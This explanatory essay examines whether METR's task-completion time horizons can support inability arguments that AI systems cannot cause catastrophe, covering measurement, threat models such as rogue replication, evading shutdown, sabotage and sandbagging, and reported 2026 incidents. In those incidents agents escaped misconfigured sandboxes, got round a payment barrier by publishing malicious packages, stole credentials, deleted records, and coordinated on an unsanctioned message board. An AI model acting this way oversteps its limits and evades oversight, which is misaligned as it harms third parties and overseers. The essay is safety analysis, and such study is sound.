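# Task-completion time horizons as a limit on what autonomous AI systems could do

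## What a time horizon measures and what an inability argument is

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is roughly the time a skilled person takes to do it. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025 to compare systems released years apart on a single scale.

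Some evaluators and forecasters have since also used the measure in arguments about catastrophe. An AI system trying to cause a disaster without human help would presumably have to carry out a long operation, such as acquiring money and computers, copying itself onto those computers and evading people who wanted to shut it down. If human experts would need months for such an operation, and the system can complete only tasks that take them a few hours, the operation looks out of its reach. The main attraction of this argument is that it seems to hold whatever the disaster is.

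### Inability arguments and the gap in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Operators in nuclear energy, aviation, rail and the offshore industry wrote safety cases before anyone proposed them for AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer might write one. The developer describes the system and where it will run, then replaces the vague claim that nothing catastrophic will happen with specific ones, for instance that the system's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) will not leave the company's server. The developer then has to show that the probability of a catastrophe over the whole deployment period stays under an agreed threshold, which the paper illustrates with 0.1 per cent.

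They explain the possible grounds for such a claim with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because the robber does not steal, because the head of a security firm vouches for its safety, or because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. In an inability argument, the AI system is like the infant: it could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if the developer removed every restriction on it.

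To make an inability argument, a developer starts with a red team, a group that thinks like an attacker. The red team lists the strategies by which the system or its users could cause the harm. For each strategy it devises proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins that the system could manage if it could do the real thing. In one of Clymer and colleagues' examples, an AI system supports itself on the internet and copies itself until it has built up substantial funds. The matching proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, through a web browser. The developer then trains the system on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, so that a failure is more likely to reflect missing ability than poor prompting. If the system still fails, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the strategy. The inference also depends on the system staying incapable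 throughout the deployment, and on the red team being about as good at finding strategies as real attackers, or the AI system itself, would be.

That final requirement is the hardest to meet. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) faced this difficulty when they drafted an inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. For conventional attacks, a developer can use past experience to pick out the easiest harmful scenarios, such as a system helping a non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer can then test the system on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string, as a stand-in for the real attack. A system that cannot help with the easiest scenarios is unlikely to help with harder ones. But for novel attacks there may be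 nothing to test, since nobody can say beforehand what they would look like. Goemans and colleagues rely instead on watching for such attacks after release and revising the safety case when one turns up. That may be tolerable for ordinary cybercrime, but it is little reassurance about a catastrophe, because the first attack might do the damage before anyone can revise the safety case.

Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will miss some routes to harm. They suggest leaving a wide margin between what the system can do and what the harm needs, and testing how well the system plans, reasoning that a poor planner will not devise a strategy the red team overlooked. The argument from time horizons extends this reasoning. If every autonomous catastrophe requires a particular ability that the system lacks, developers don't need to list the possible strategies, because the limit also covers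 routes nobody has thought of. The ability to keep a long piece of work on course is a natural candidate, and measuring it in hours of human work lets a developer state the margin as a ratio. The argument depends on a premise about what every route requires, including routes that nobody can inspect.

Even proponents of inability arguments do not expect them to keep working as AI systems become more powerful. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but as evidence that extends poorly to more powerful systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise forecasts that early safety cases will rest on inability and later ones will need other grounds.

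### How METR measures a horizon

METR chose to measure task length because of a puzzle that David Rein, who co-wrote the original study, describes in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 podcast interview. Models could solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the work, attributes these failures more to trouble stringing actions together than to any single step. Rein's intuition is that the time a task takes a person with the right expertise roughly tracks the number of actions it requires. If he is right, task length is a reasonable proxy for how many actions a system must string together, which is what the inability argument depends on.

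Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files probably holds a password. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went much further and included more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot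 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The tasks in the original suite are self-contained and well specified, and a program scores the results. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task involves other agents, few involve a scarce resource, a single mistake seldom ruins an attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. An operation that people were trying to stop would differ in all these respects.

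To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and the study draws on more than 800 timed attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (multiply the n times together and take the nth root), which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves. Tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, are instead each counted as eight hours, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent about that long.

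When METR estimates how long a task takes people, it drops failed attempts, which makes the hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failures back in and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent, although the speed at which they double hardly changed. The people METR times are also new to each problem. Kwa and colleagues gave some real maintenance jobs from one of METR's own code repositories to both its maintainers and outside contractors, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments across ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the AI agents failed at it in all of some thirty attempts. The contractor's time was the better guide to how the agents would do. So anyone who compares a horizon with the length of a harmful operation should estimate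 how long the operation would take a capable person new to the work, since the time needed by someone who already knows it would make the operation look too short.

METR then runs agents on the tasks. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. METR now does six runs per task, and human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

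All this yields, for each agent, a cloud of success rates against task lengths. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to it, a falling S-shape, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom. With t for the length of a task, it comes to

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where S(t) is the predicted success rate, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls away. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and S is one half, whatever b is. Reading off the horizon therefore means finding the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. The formula is easier to grasp in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures, which come to (h/t)^b. Doubling the length of a task divides the odds by 2^b.

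GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since superseded, makes a convenient example because two points on its curve are public. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50 per cent horizon and 25 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon. Those two points fix the curve. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, so (137/25)^b = 4, and b comes out at about 0.815. Everything else follows:

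| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over two-fifths, with no length at which it abruptly stops succeeding. This gradual decline is typical of the models Kwa and colleagues tested. The models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.8 and 1.

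The curve assumes that a tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Estimates in the flat range, such as GPT-5's 25 minutes, are also uncertain, because a small change in the success rate would shift them a lot.

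### Three misreadings

A time horizon measures how difficult the work is that a system can do, and a short horizon does not limit how long the system can keep running. The most common mistake is to take the horizon for the time an agent can run by itself, a reading METR explicitly rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour task may take an agent only a fraction of that time. Running unattended for a week would not give an agent a week-long horizon either, since it might spend the week on small jobs, and METR counts work as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the main researchers on the original study describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour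 that the system can replace half the time.

A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the system can do every two-hour job. The horizon is measured on tasks from software and neighbouring fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the 50 per cent success rate is an average over tasks on which the system's results vary widely. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Success therefore depends mostly on which task the agent gets, and only partly on luck in a given attempt. This is a problem for an inability argument, because an operation that happened to consist of tasks from the first third would be far more likely to succeed than the 50 per cent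 rate suggests.

Finally, a system can still fail tasks shorter than its horizon. By the curve above, GPT-5 fails one-hour tasks about a third of the time and fifteen-minute tasks about one time in seven. METR therefore warned in its January note against handing over all work below the horizon, since some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon. Estimating one would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the scoring. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98 per cent, and every 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

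## The argument from short horizons to low risk, premise by premise

The two fullest versions of the argument are from 2025. In one, a forecaster compares a two-hour horizon with a year of human work. In the other, METR assesses a new OpenAI model and asks how dangerous its successors could become within six months. Newer systems have long since overtaken those in both versions, but the reasoning is the same for any system with a measured horizon.

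### A work-year against two hours

The forecaster's version covers only catastrophes that kill at least 100 million people and that AI systems cause on their own, so it leaves out people who use AI to make, say, a biological weapon. The forecaster guessed that such a catastrophe would take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour. To be cautious, the forecaster used a far lower figure, one work-year or 2,000 hours, as the minimum horizon a system would need to cause one. The longest horizon at the time was about two hours, a thousandth of that.

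The margin is the ratio of the length that a harmful operation requires to the measured horizon. A margin of 1,000 is about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. Horizons were then doubling roughly every six months, so ten doublings would take about five years. Closing the margin within six months would require the horizon to double about every two and a half weeks.

The forecaster then looked for past breakthroughs big enough to close such a gap. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, seems to have been equal to 9 to 15 months of ordinary progress, based on estimates of how much computation it saved. Closing the gap would take five breakthroughs of that size in half a year, and the transformer took two years to lead to GPT-2. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may have been equal to five years of progress or more, but only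 in its own field. A similar jump in programming could automate AI research, which might then quickly produce further breakthroughs. The forecaster thought this was the most likely way to reach a one-year horizon within six months, and put the chance of reaching it in that time by any route at about 3 per cent.

The forecaster gave two caveats that matter more than the 3 per cent estimate. Time horizons might be entirely the wrong scale for measuring danger, and a system that can do week-long tasks might suddenly become able to do year-long ones.

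### METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR reasoned in a similar way, with a much smaller margin, when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's system card for the model, which describes its safety tests, summarises the results. After three weeks of work, METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or sabotage AI development. It also thought the model unlikely to manage rogue replication, which means acquiring and keeping the resources to run independently of humans while evading shutdown.

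METR added that these conclusions held "with some margin". They would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. The time horizon had grown from about an hour and a half to about two and a quarter hours between those models, so the margin was a factor of 1.5.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's release, paraphrases METR as saying that dangerous operations often need weeks of work, so it would not worry until a model's time horizon reached about 40 hours at 50 per cent reliability or 8 hours at 80 per cent. GPT-5's horizons were 17 to 19 times shorter than these, a gap of a little over four doublings. OpenAI's summary gives no threshold in hours.

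David Rein mentioned the same 40 hours in his AXRP interview, recorded that September. He thought that if AI systems had a horizon of one working week, people could plausibly delegate weeks of work to them, which might speed up AI progress quite a bit. He called the figure a heuristic and said that METR did not really know the answer. METR staff's tentative threshold was therefore about one-fiftieth of the forecaster's 2,000 hours.

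METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, sets out the reasoning in more detail. METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then extended the past trend and took 20 hours as the upper limit on what OpenAI's models might reach over the next six months. Finally, it asked whether a 20-hour horizon would be enough for either of two threat models, or routes by which a system could cause harm. These were a tenfold speed-up of AI research and rogue replication, both of which METR regards as precursors of an AI takeover.

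METR no longer assessed sabotage inside AI companies in general in this report, because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover. In the August report, it had also said that its conclusions would survive an improvement of a certain size. That is close to circular, since the question is how large the next improvement will be. In November it specified a period of six months instead.

METR wrote that, with a 20-hour limit, OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time at projects that take a software engineer over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. They would also fail more than a fifth of the time at some tasks that take a day. METR concluded that such agents were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold, because that would require automating nearly all of the engineering. It thought rogue replication very unlikely, because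 an agent would have to hold out against law enforcement and fraud investigators. It therefore rated the overall takeover risk from OpenAI's models over those six months as very low, unless an algorithmic breakthrough or an exceptionally large increase in computing power broke the trend.

### What METR added to the number

The horizon was only part of METR's evidence. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of the assumptions behind its assessment and asked the company to confirm them. METR had first tried this with GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the answers made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

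For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and that training had not directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The measured abilities were consistent with the growth in training compute, and OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. It had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and let it perform security-critical functions only with some human oversight. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information relevant to the 20-hour limit.

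Such statements cover possibilities that a test score cannot exclude. A low horizon means little if the model is underperforming on purpose, if the company has a much better scaffold in-house, or if it is about to train a far larger model. But METR did not verify OpenAI's answers and had to assume for the assessment that they were true. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

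METR also checked its horizon estimate by trying other scaffolds. When it counted cheating as success and dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizon came to about five and a quarter hours. It also set two projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. The model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. METR found no sign of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. It calls this evidence weak, and it had not reviewed the reasoning in most of its main test runs.

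The rest of METR's evidence came from real use. Agents that solved many hour-long programming problems in tests made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party. In a randomised trial that METR had run, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. METR inferred from such cases that benchmarks usually overstate what agents can do, and it treated the horizon as a rough upper limit on their abilities in practice.

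The trial measured how much AI tools help people, so it bears directly on METR's conclusion about the speed of AI research. It is only indirect evidence about METR's other conclusion, which concerns what an agent could do alone on a rented server. Rein said in the interview that the trial had made him less sure of the 40-hour heuristic and more uncertain in general about how AI systems and people work together.

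### The six premises

Stated generally, with R for a number of hours of expert human work, the argument has six premises:

1. Every autonomous catastrophe needs an operation that would take human experts at least R hours.
2. Nobody, including the AI system, can split that operation into tasks within the system's reach. R is then also its required length, the human working time of the longest task that it cannot do without.
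3. The measured horizon is an upper estimate of the system's ability on software tasks.
4. A system whose horizon is far below R has a negligible chance of completing a task of length R.
5. The system's horizon on the work that the operation involves is no longer than its horizon on software.
6. All of this stays true for the whole period that the argument covers.

The conclusion follows if all six premises hold. Suppose a system tries to cause a catastrophe during the period. It must carry out an operation of at least R hours, and because the operation cannot be split, it must complete a single task of that length. Its real horizon on software is no longer than its measured one, and its horizon on the work the operation requires is no longer than its real horizon on software. Both are far below R, so the system has a negligible chance of completing the task. If this stays true until the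 period ends, the chance of a catastrophe is negligible too.

For the argument to hold, the chance of success must be negligible across all attempts combined. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent attempts would produce at least one success about 63 per cent of the time. An AI system can run as a million copies, so an argument that considers only one attempt is incomplete.

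The premises about quantities don't have to hold exactly, because the margin can absorb some error. If h is the measured horizon, the margin that remains after errors is

remaining margin = (R / h) / (s × k × d × g)

Here s is the factor by which splitting shortens the longest task, k is the factor by which the real horizon exceeds the measured one, d is the ratio of the horizon on the relevant work to the horizon on software, and g is the factor by which horizons grow during the period. The errors multiply, so several modest ones can together eliminate a large margin.

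The forecaster's margin of 1,000 shrinks if the longest task in the operation takes a working month instead of a year, which makes s 12. It shrinks further if better elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, would double the horizon, and if the horizon doubles again within the six months. With all three changes and d at 1, the remaining margin is about 21. These numbers are illustrative, but none is extreme.

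METR has a smaller margin. Its 20-hour limit already allows for growth, and it is only half of a 40-hour threshold. METR could answer that agents do worse in real settings than on its benchmark. Worse performance makes k smaller than 1 in the formula, which widens the margin, but nobody had measured by how much for the operations in question.

### How well the two versions support the premises

The forecaster's version is weakest on whether the operation can be split. Its estimate of decades of skilled work is for the total labour, however people divided it. A time horizon concerns the length of single tasks, and METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one long task. A catastrophe could therefore take centuries of labour without containing any single task longer than a week. The forecaster cautiously lowered the estimate to one year, but that is still an estimate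 of total labour and does not show how long the longest task is.

It is also unclear what a 2,000-hour horizon would be. METR pointed out in its January 2026 note that most human projects lasting months require collaboration, which its own tasks do not. A three-year horizon could mean that a system matches a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who does the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer, because its tasks cannot settle this. The forecaster is therefore comparing a measured number with one that nobody has defined precisely, although a margin of a factor of 1,000 leaves room for considerable vagueness.

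METR's November report considers only two precursors to catastrophe, so it doesn't cover every possible catastrophe. METR notes that one might happen without either precursor if AI agents sabotaged the work of AI developers or of other institutions that depend on them.

The report also says little about splitting, apparently because METR uses the horizon more as an index of general competence than as a limit on the length of an operation. An agent that fails half its 20-hour programming projects is probably too unreliable to keep a hidden operation going while fraud investigators look for it, even if no single task in the operation takes 20 hours. On this reading, METR doesn't need the premises about length and splitting, but it does need the empirical premise that systems acquire the dangerous abilities only at horizons well above 20 hours.

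That version avoids the problem of splitting, but it is harder to test. METR drew on its experience of earlier agents, which did worse in real settings than on benchmarks. None of those agents had a horizon near 20 hours, so METR had to assume that the same gap would persist among agents several times more capable. METR's claim about success rates is also modest, since an agent that fails more than half its 20-hour projects may still complete many of them. METR's assessment therefore depends heavily on how much worse agents do outside the tests.

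Both versions assume that progress will continue at roughly its past pace over the period covered. The forecaster estimated how likely a break in the trend was, while METR limited its conclusion to the case where no break occurs.

### The number alone, or the number among other evidence

In the strong form of this argument, the horizon alone rules out the harm, because it is so far below the required length that other evidence matters little. In the weak form, a short horizon is one piece of evidence among several, and the others help show that the measurement is sound and relevant.

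The forecaster makes the strong use, with caveats. The case rests entirely on the 1,000-fold margin, and the forecaster discusses breakthroughs only to consider how fast that margin could disappear. METR makes the weak use, because its conclusion also depends on OpenAI's assurances, the transcripts, the other benchmark scores and how agents have performed in real settings.

A weak use of the argument can become a strong one when others repeat it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, compares GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with a "weeks-long" threshold for autonomous replication, citing METR. The passage omits the assurances and the checks, and it mistakes the horizon for the time GPT-5 takes to complete a task. Even so, the survey does not present the gap as very reassuring, and says the remaining barriers could fall within a few generations of models.

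The difference between the two uses mattered in practice in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same scaffold. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and exceeded 270 hours when METR counted it as success. A 40-hour threshold lies between the two, so no one could tell from the horizon alone whether the model was above it. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

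METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The weak use therefore still held without its central number, but with less support than it had in 2025. Comparing a new model with the best existing ones can show that it is not a great leap, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the existing models are known to be safe.

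By autumn 2026 METR had reframed its main questions. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to study incidents inside AI companies and whether training may hide evidence of worse misalignment. It also wants to know whether a company's internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up the company's own progress. A long horizon might make all of these worries more serious, but a short one would not resolve any of them by itself.

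## How long an operation an autonomous catastrophe would need

The argument's first premise is that every autonomous catastrophe would need at least R hours of expert human work. METR knows how long its programming tasks take because it pays people to do them and times them. Nobody can time a catastrophe this way, and neither version of the argument bases its estimate of R on timing people doing even part of one.

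### Where the figures come from

The forecaster chose the 2,000-hour floor by cutting down a guess of decades or centuries that had no breakdown into steps. Thirty years of work is about 60,000 hours, so even at the low end the cut is thirtyfold. Without a breakdown into steps, nobody can tell how large the error in the guess might be, or whether a thirtyfold cut is enough to allow for it.

METR's 20-hour figure is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. METR sampled plausible growth rates from OpenAI's past models, allowed for the company having a similar model in-house about two months before release, and took a result near the top of the range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then settled on 20 hours because most ways of extrapolating stayed below that. METR's only claim about what a catastrophe needs is that a horizon under 20 hours is too short.

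Rein describes his 40 hours as a heuristic. The proposed requirements range from somewhere above 20 hours to 2,000 hours, and nobody has the data to choose between them. METR does give reasons, which differ between its two threat models.

### A tenfold speed-up of AI research

METR's first threat model is AI systems that make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or that otherwise set off a rapid increase in AI abilities. The resulting AI could be dangerous if someone stole it or the developer handled it carelessly.

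METR's reason for thinking this far off is that people have to check what the AI produces. Let p be the share of a researcher's work that AI does, and r the time a person spends checking that work, as a fraction of the time it would take to do it by hand. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p × r)

If checking AI's work took no time, AI would have to do 90 per cent of the work to make researchers ten times as fast. If checking takes a twentieth of the time researchers would need to do the work themselves, the share rises to about 95 per cent. If it takes a tenth, AI has to do everything, and if it takes longer, even that is not enough. METR thinks that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require nearly all engineering to run with minimal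 oversight.

This is a good argument about oversight, but it contains no task length. The horizon affects it only indirectly. An agent that fails half its 20-hour projects produces work that people must check, so r stays high. METR does not say how long the horizon must be before people can safely stop checking, and the answer probably varies by task. Where a program can score the result, as with code that only has to run faster, checking may take little effort even when the agent often fails.

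Tenfold is also only one possible danger line. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts the line at a threefold increase in the pace of progress. If a company's better algorithms currently halve the computing power it needs each year, tripling the pace would mean three halvings a year, or eight times as much effective computing power. The essay estimates that AI would have to be able to automate more than 75 per cent of research tasks to triple the pace. The formula above gives a similar answer, about 74 per cent when checking takes a tenth of the time, although the two measures differ because the pace of progress also depends on computing power for experiments. A system could automate three-quarters of research tasks well before it automated nearly all of them, so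 an argument that holds for METR's tenfold line may fail for Forethought's threefold one.

Companies have not set this threshold in hours either. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

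### Rogue replication

The obstacle to rogue replication is other people, such as the police and fraud investigators. METR expects that, to hold out against them, agents would need to carry out much more complex operations, much more reliably, than agents on the past trend could.

The length of such an operation is hard to express in hours, partly because evading shutdown has no finishing time. If, for illustration, a hidden agent had a 3 per cent chance each day of making a mistake that got it shut down, it would have a 40 per cent chance of lasting a month and almost none of lasting a year. Its survival would depend on that daily error rate, which could be low for an agent that does only small jobs or high for one that can manage long projects.

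If each copy of a model has a 3 per cent chance of being lost per day but makes new copies faster than that, the population grows even though no single copy lasts long. METR's case is stronger if many copies are lost at once, which could happen because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A payment pattern that exposes one copy may expose hundreds. The risk depends more on how much shutdowns would cluster than on the length of any task, and a benchmark without opponents cannot measure that clustering.

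One item on METR's list of projects longer than 20 hours resembles part of rogue replication. The task is to set up a system that keeps a language model running when hardware fails, which could well be useful to an agent hosted on rented computers. But the task is hypothetical, its length is METR's estimate, and an agent might be able to download software that does most of the work.

### Sabotage inside a developer

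Both of METR's threat models require broad competence. An AI system working inside an AI company may be able to do harm with much less, because it already has computing power, access to code and some trust.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) describes, in general terms, agents that sabotage safety work, set up an unauthorised deployment of AI inside the company, or plant malware in its development systems. The act itself may be short. The harm comes later, when the company trains and releases systems that it wrongly believes to be safe, and the company's own staff and machines do most of the labour in between. The total labour behind such a catastrophe could therefore be estimated at centuries, but that estimate would not show how much of it the saboteur had to do.

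Anthropic's definition of the risk allows for a delay between an AI's actions and the catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed no significant risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic rated the risk very low but not negligible.

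METR left general sabotage out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report for practical reasons. It was difficult to choose which kinds to cover, and a convincing assessment might require much closer work with the developer. Neither reason implies that a short time horizon rules sabotage out. The report's most direct evidence about sabotage is OpenAI's assurance that it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, which would limit what the model could reach whatever its time horizon.

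Sabotage may not be easy. One damaged test or hidden flaw is far from a catastrophe, and colleagues, later tests or a newer model might catch it. A saboteur that had to keep a deception consistent through months of review would need something like a long horizon. Whether sabotage needs only a short horizon depends on how often the company checks its own work, which varies between companies and can change within a week.

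### A widespread cyberattack

A commenter on the forecaster's post offered a more direct counterexample to the 2,000-hour floor. The commenter argued that coordinated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure around the world could plausibly kill 100 million people, and that no part of such an attack obviously takes a very long time. The commenter also doubted that a catastrophe has to include any year-long task that can't be divided into shorter ones.

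The commenter listed four obstacles in 2025: limited programming skill, limited ability to make an acceptable plan and carry it out without blundering, too little access to unmonitored computing power, and alignment, meaning the systems did not try. Only the planning ability looked much like a time horizon. Even so, the commenter would not have been very surprised if a system capable of the attack was still unreliable on one-day AI research tasks.

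This is one person's judgement, and the commenter still thought the scenario very unlikely in the near term. The death toll is also uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a route to catastrophe is a chain of steps (an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to recover), and that evidence for one step does not support the others. Skilled hacking by AI systems is evidence about the first step only. To cause 100 million deaths, the damage would also have to happen faster than people could repair it.

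The counterexample still shifts the burden of proof to the forecaster, who had assumed that because killing so many people is difficult, it must take a long operation. In the commenter's scenario, the difficulty could come from the number of targets instead, and many agents can attack many targets at once.

### Intrusions in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems several times during tests or other work. None of these incidents was catastrophic, but they show which parts of the routes to catastrophe current systems can already carry out.

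Anthropic disclosed three cases in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. In every case, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. To get an email address, the model needed a phone number, which cost money. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then found a free disposable email service, opened an account on the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

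In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work by a single agent. Those hours can't be compared with a time horizon, which is measured in human time. The Mythos 5 case is relevant to rogue replication because the model hit one of the barriers that are supposed to stop an agent from acquiring resources. It could not pay for a phone number, and it found a way around the barrier without one.

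Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but narrow. The models never went beyond trying to solve their exercises, did not coordinate with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done. The models' aims therefore seem to have limited the damage, and nothing in the incidents suggests that a short time horizon stopped them from doing worse.

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent working without the safeguards of the public models was assigned ordinary research on medical spending in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the program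 files, and created a small test file.

The agent reached no personal information, according to the government. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had not been heavily protected. The slow detection is more troubling for METR's case against rogue replication, which relies on alert opponents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' runs, but Australian agencies had still not detected it when OpenAI emailed the authorities on 10 September, nearly three months after the event. An agent supporting itself through fraud would be easier to notice, since its victims would complain.

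The largest incident took place in July. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, OpenAI was testing the maximum hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype when the models got into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the platform over six days, as reported in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents were trying to get past the test. In a similar case earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site (Nolan, 2026).

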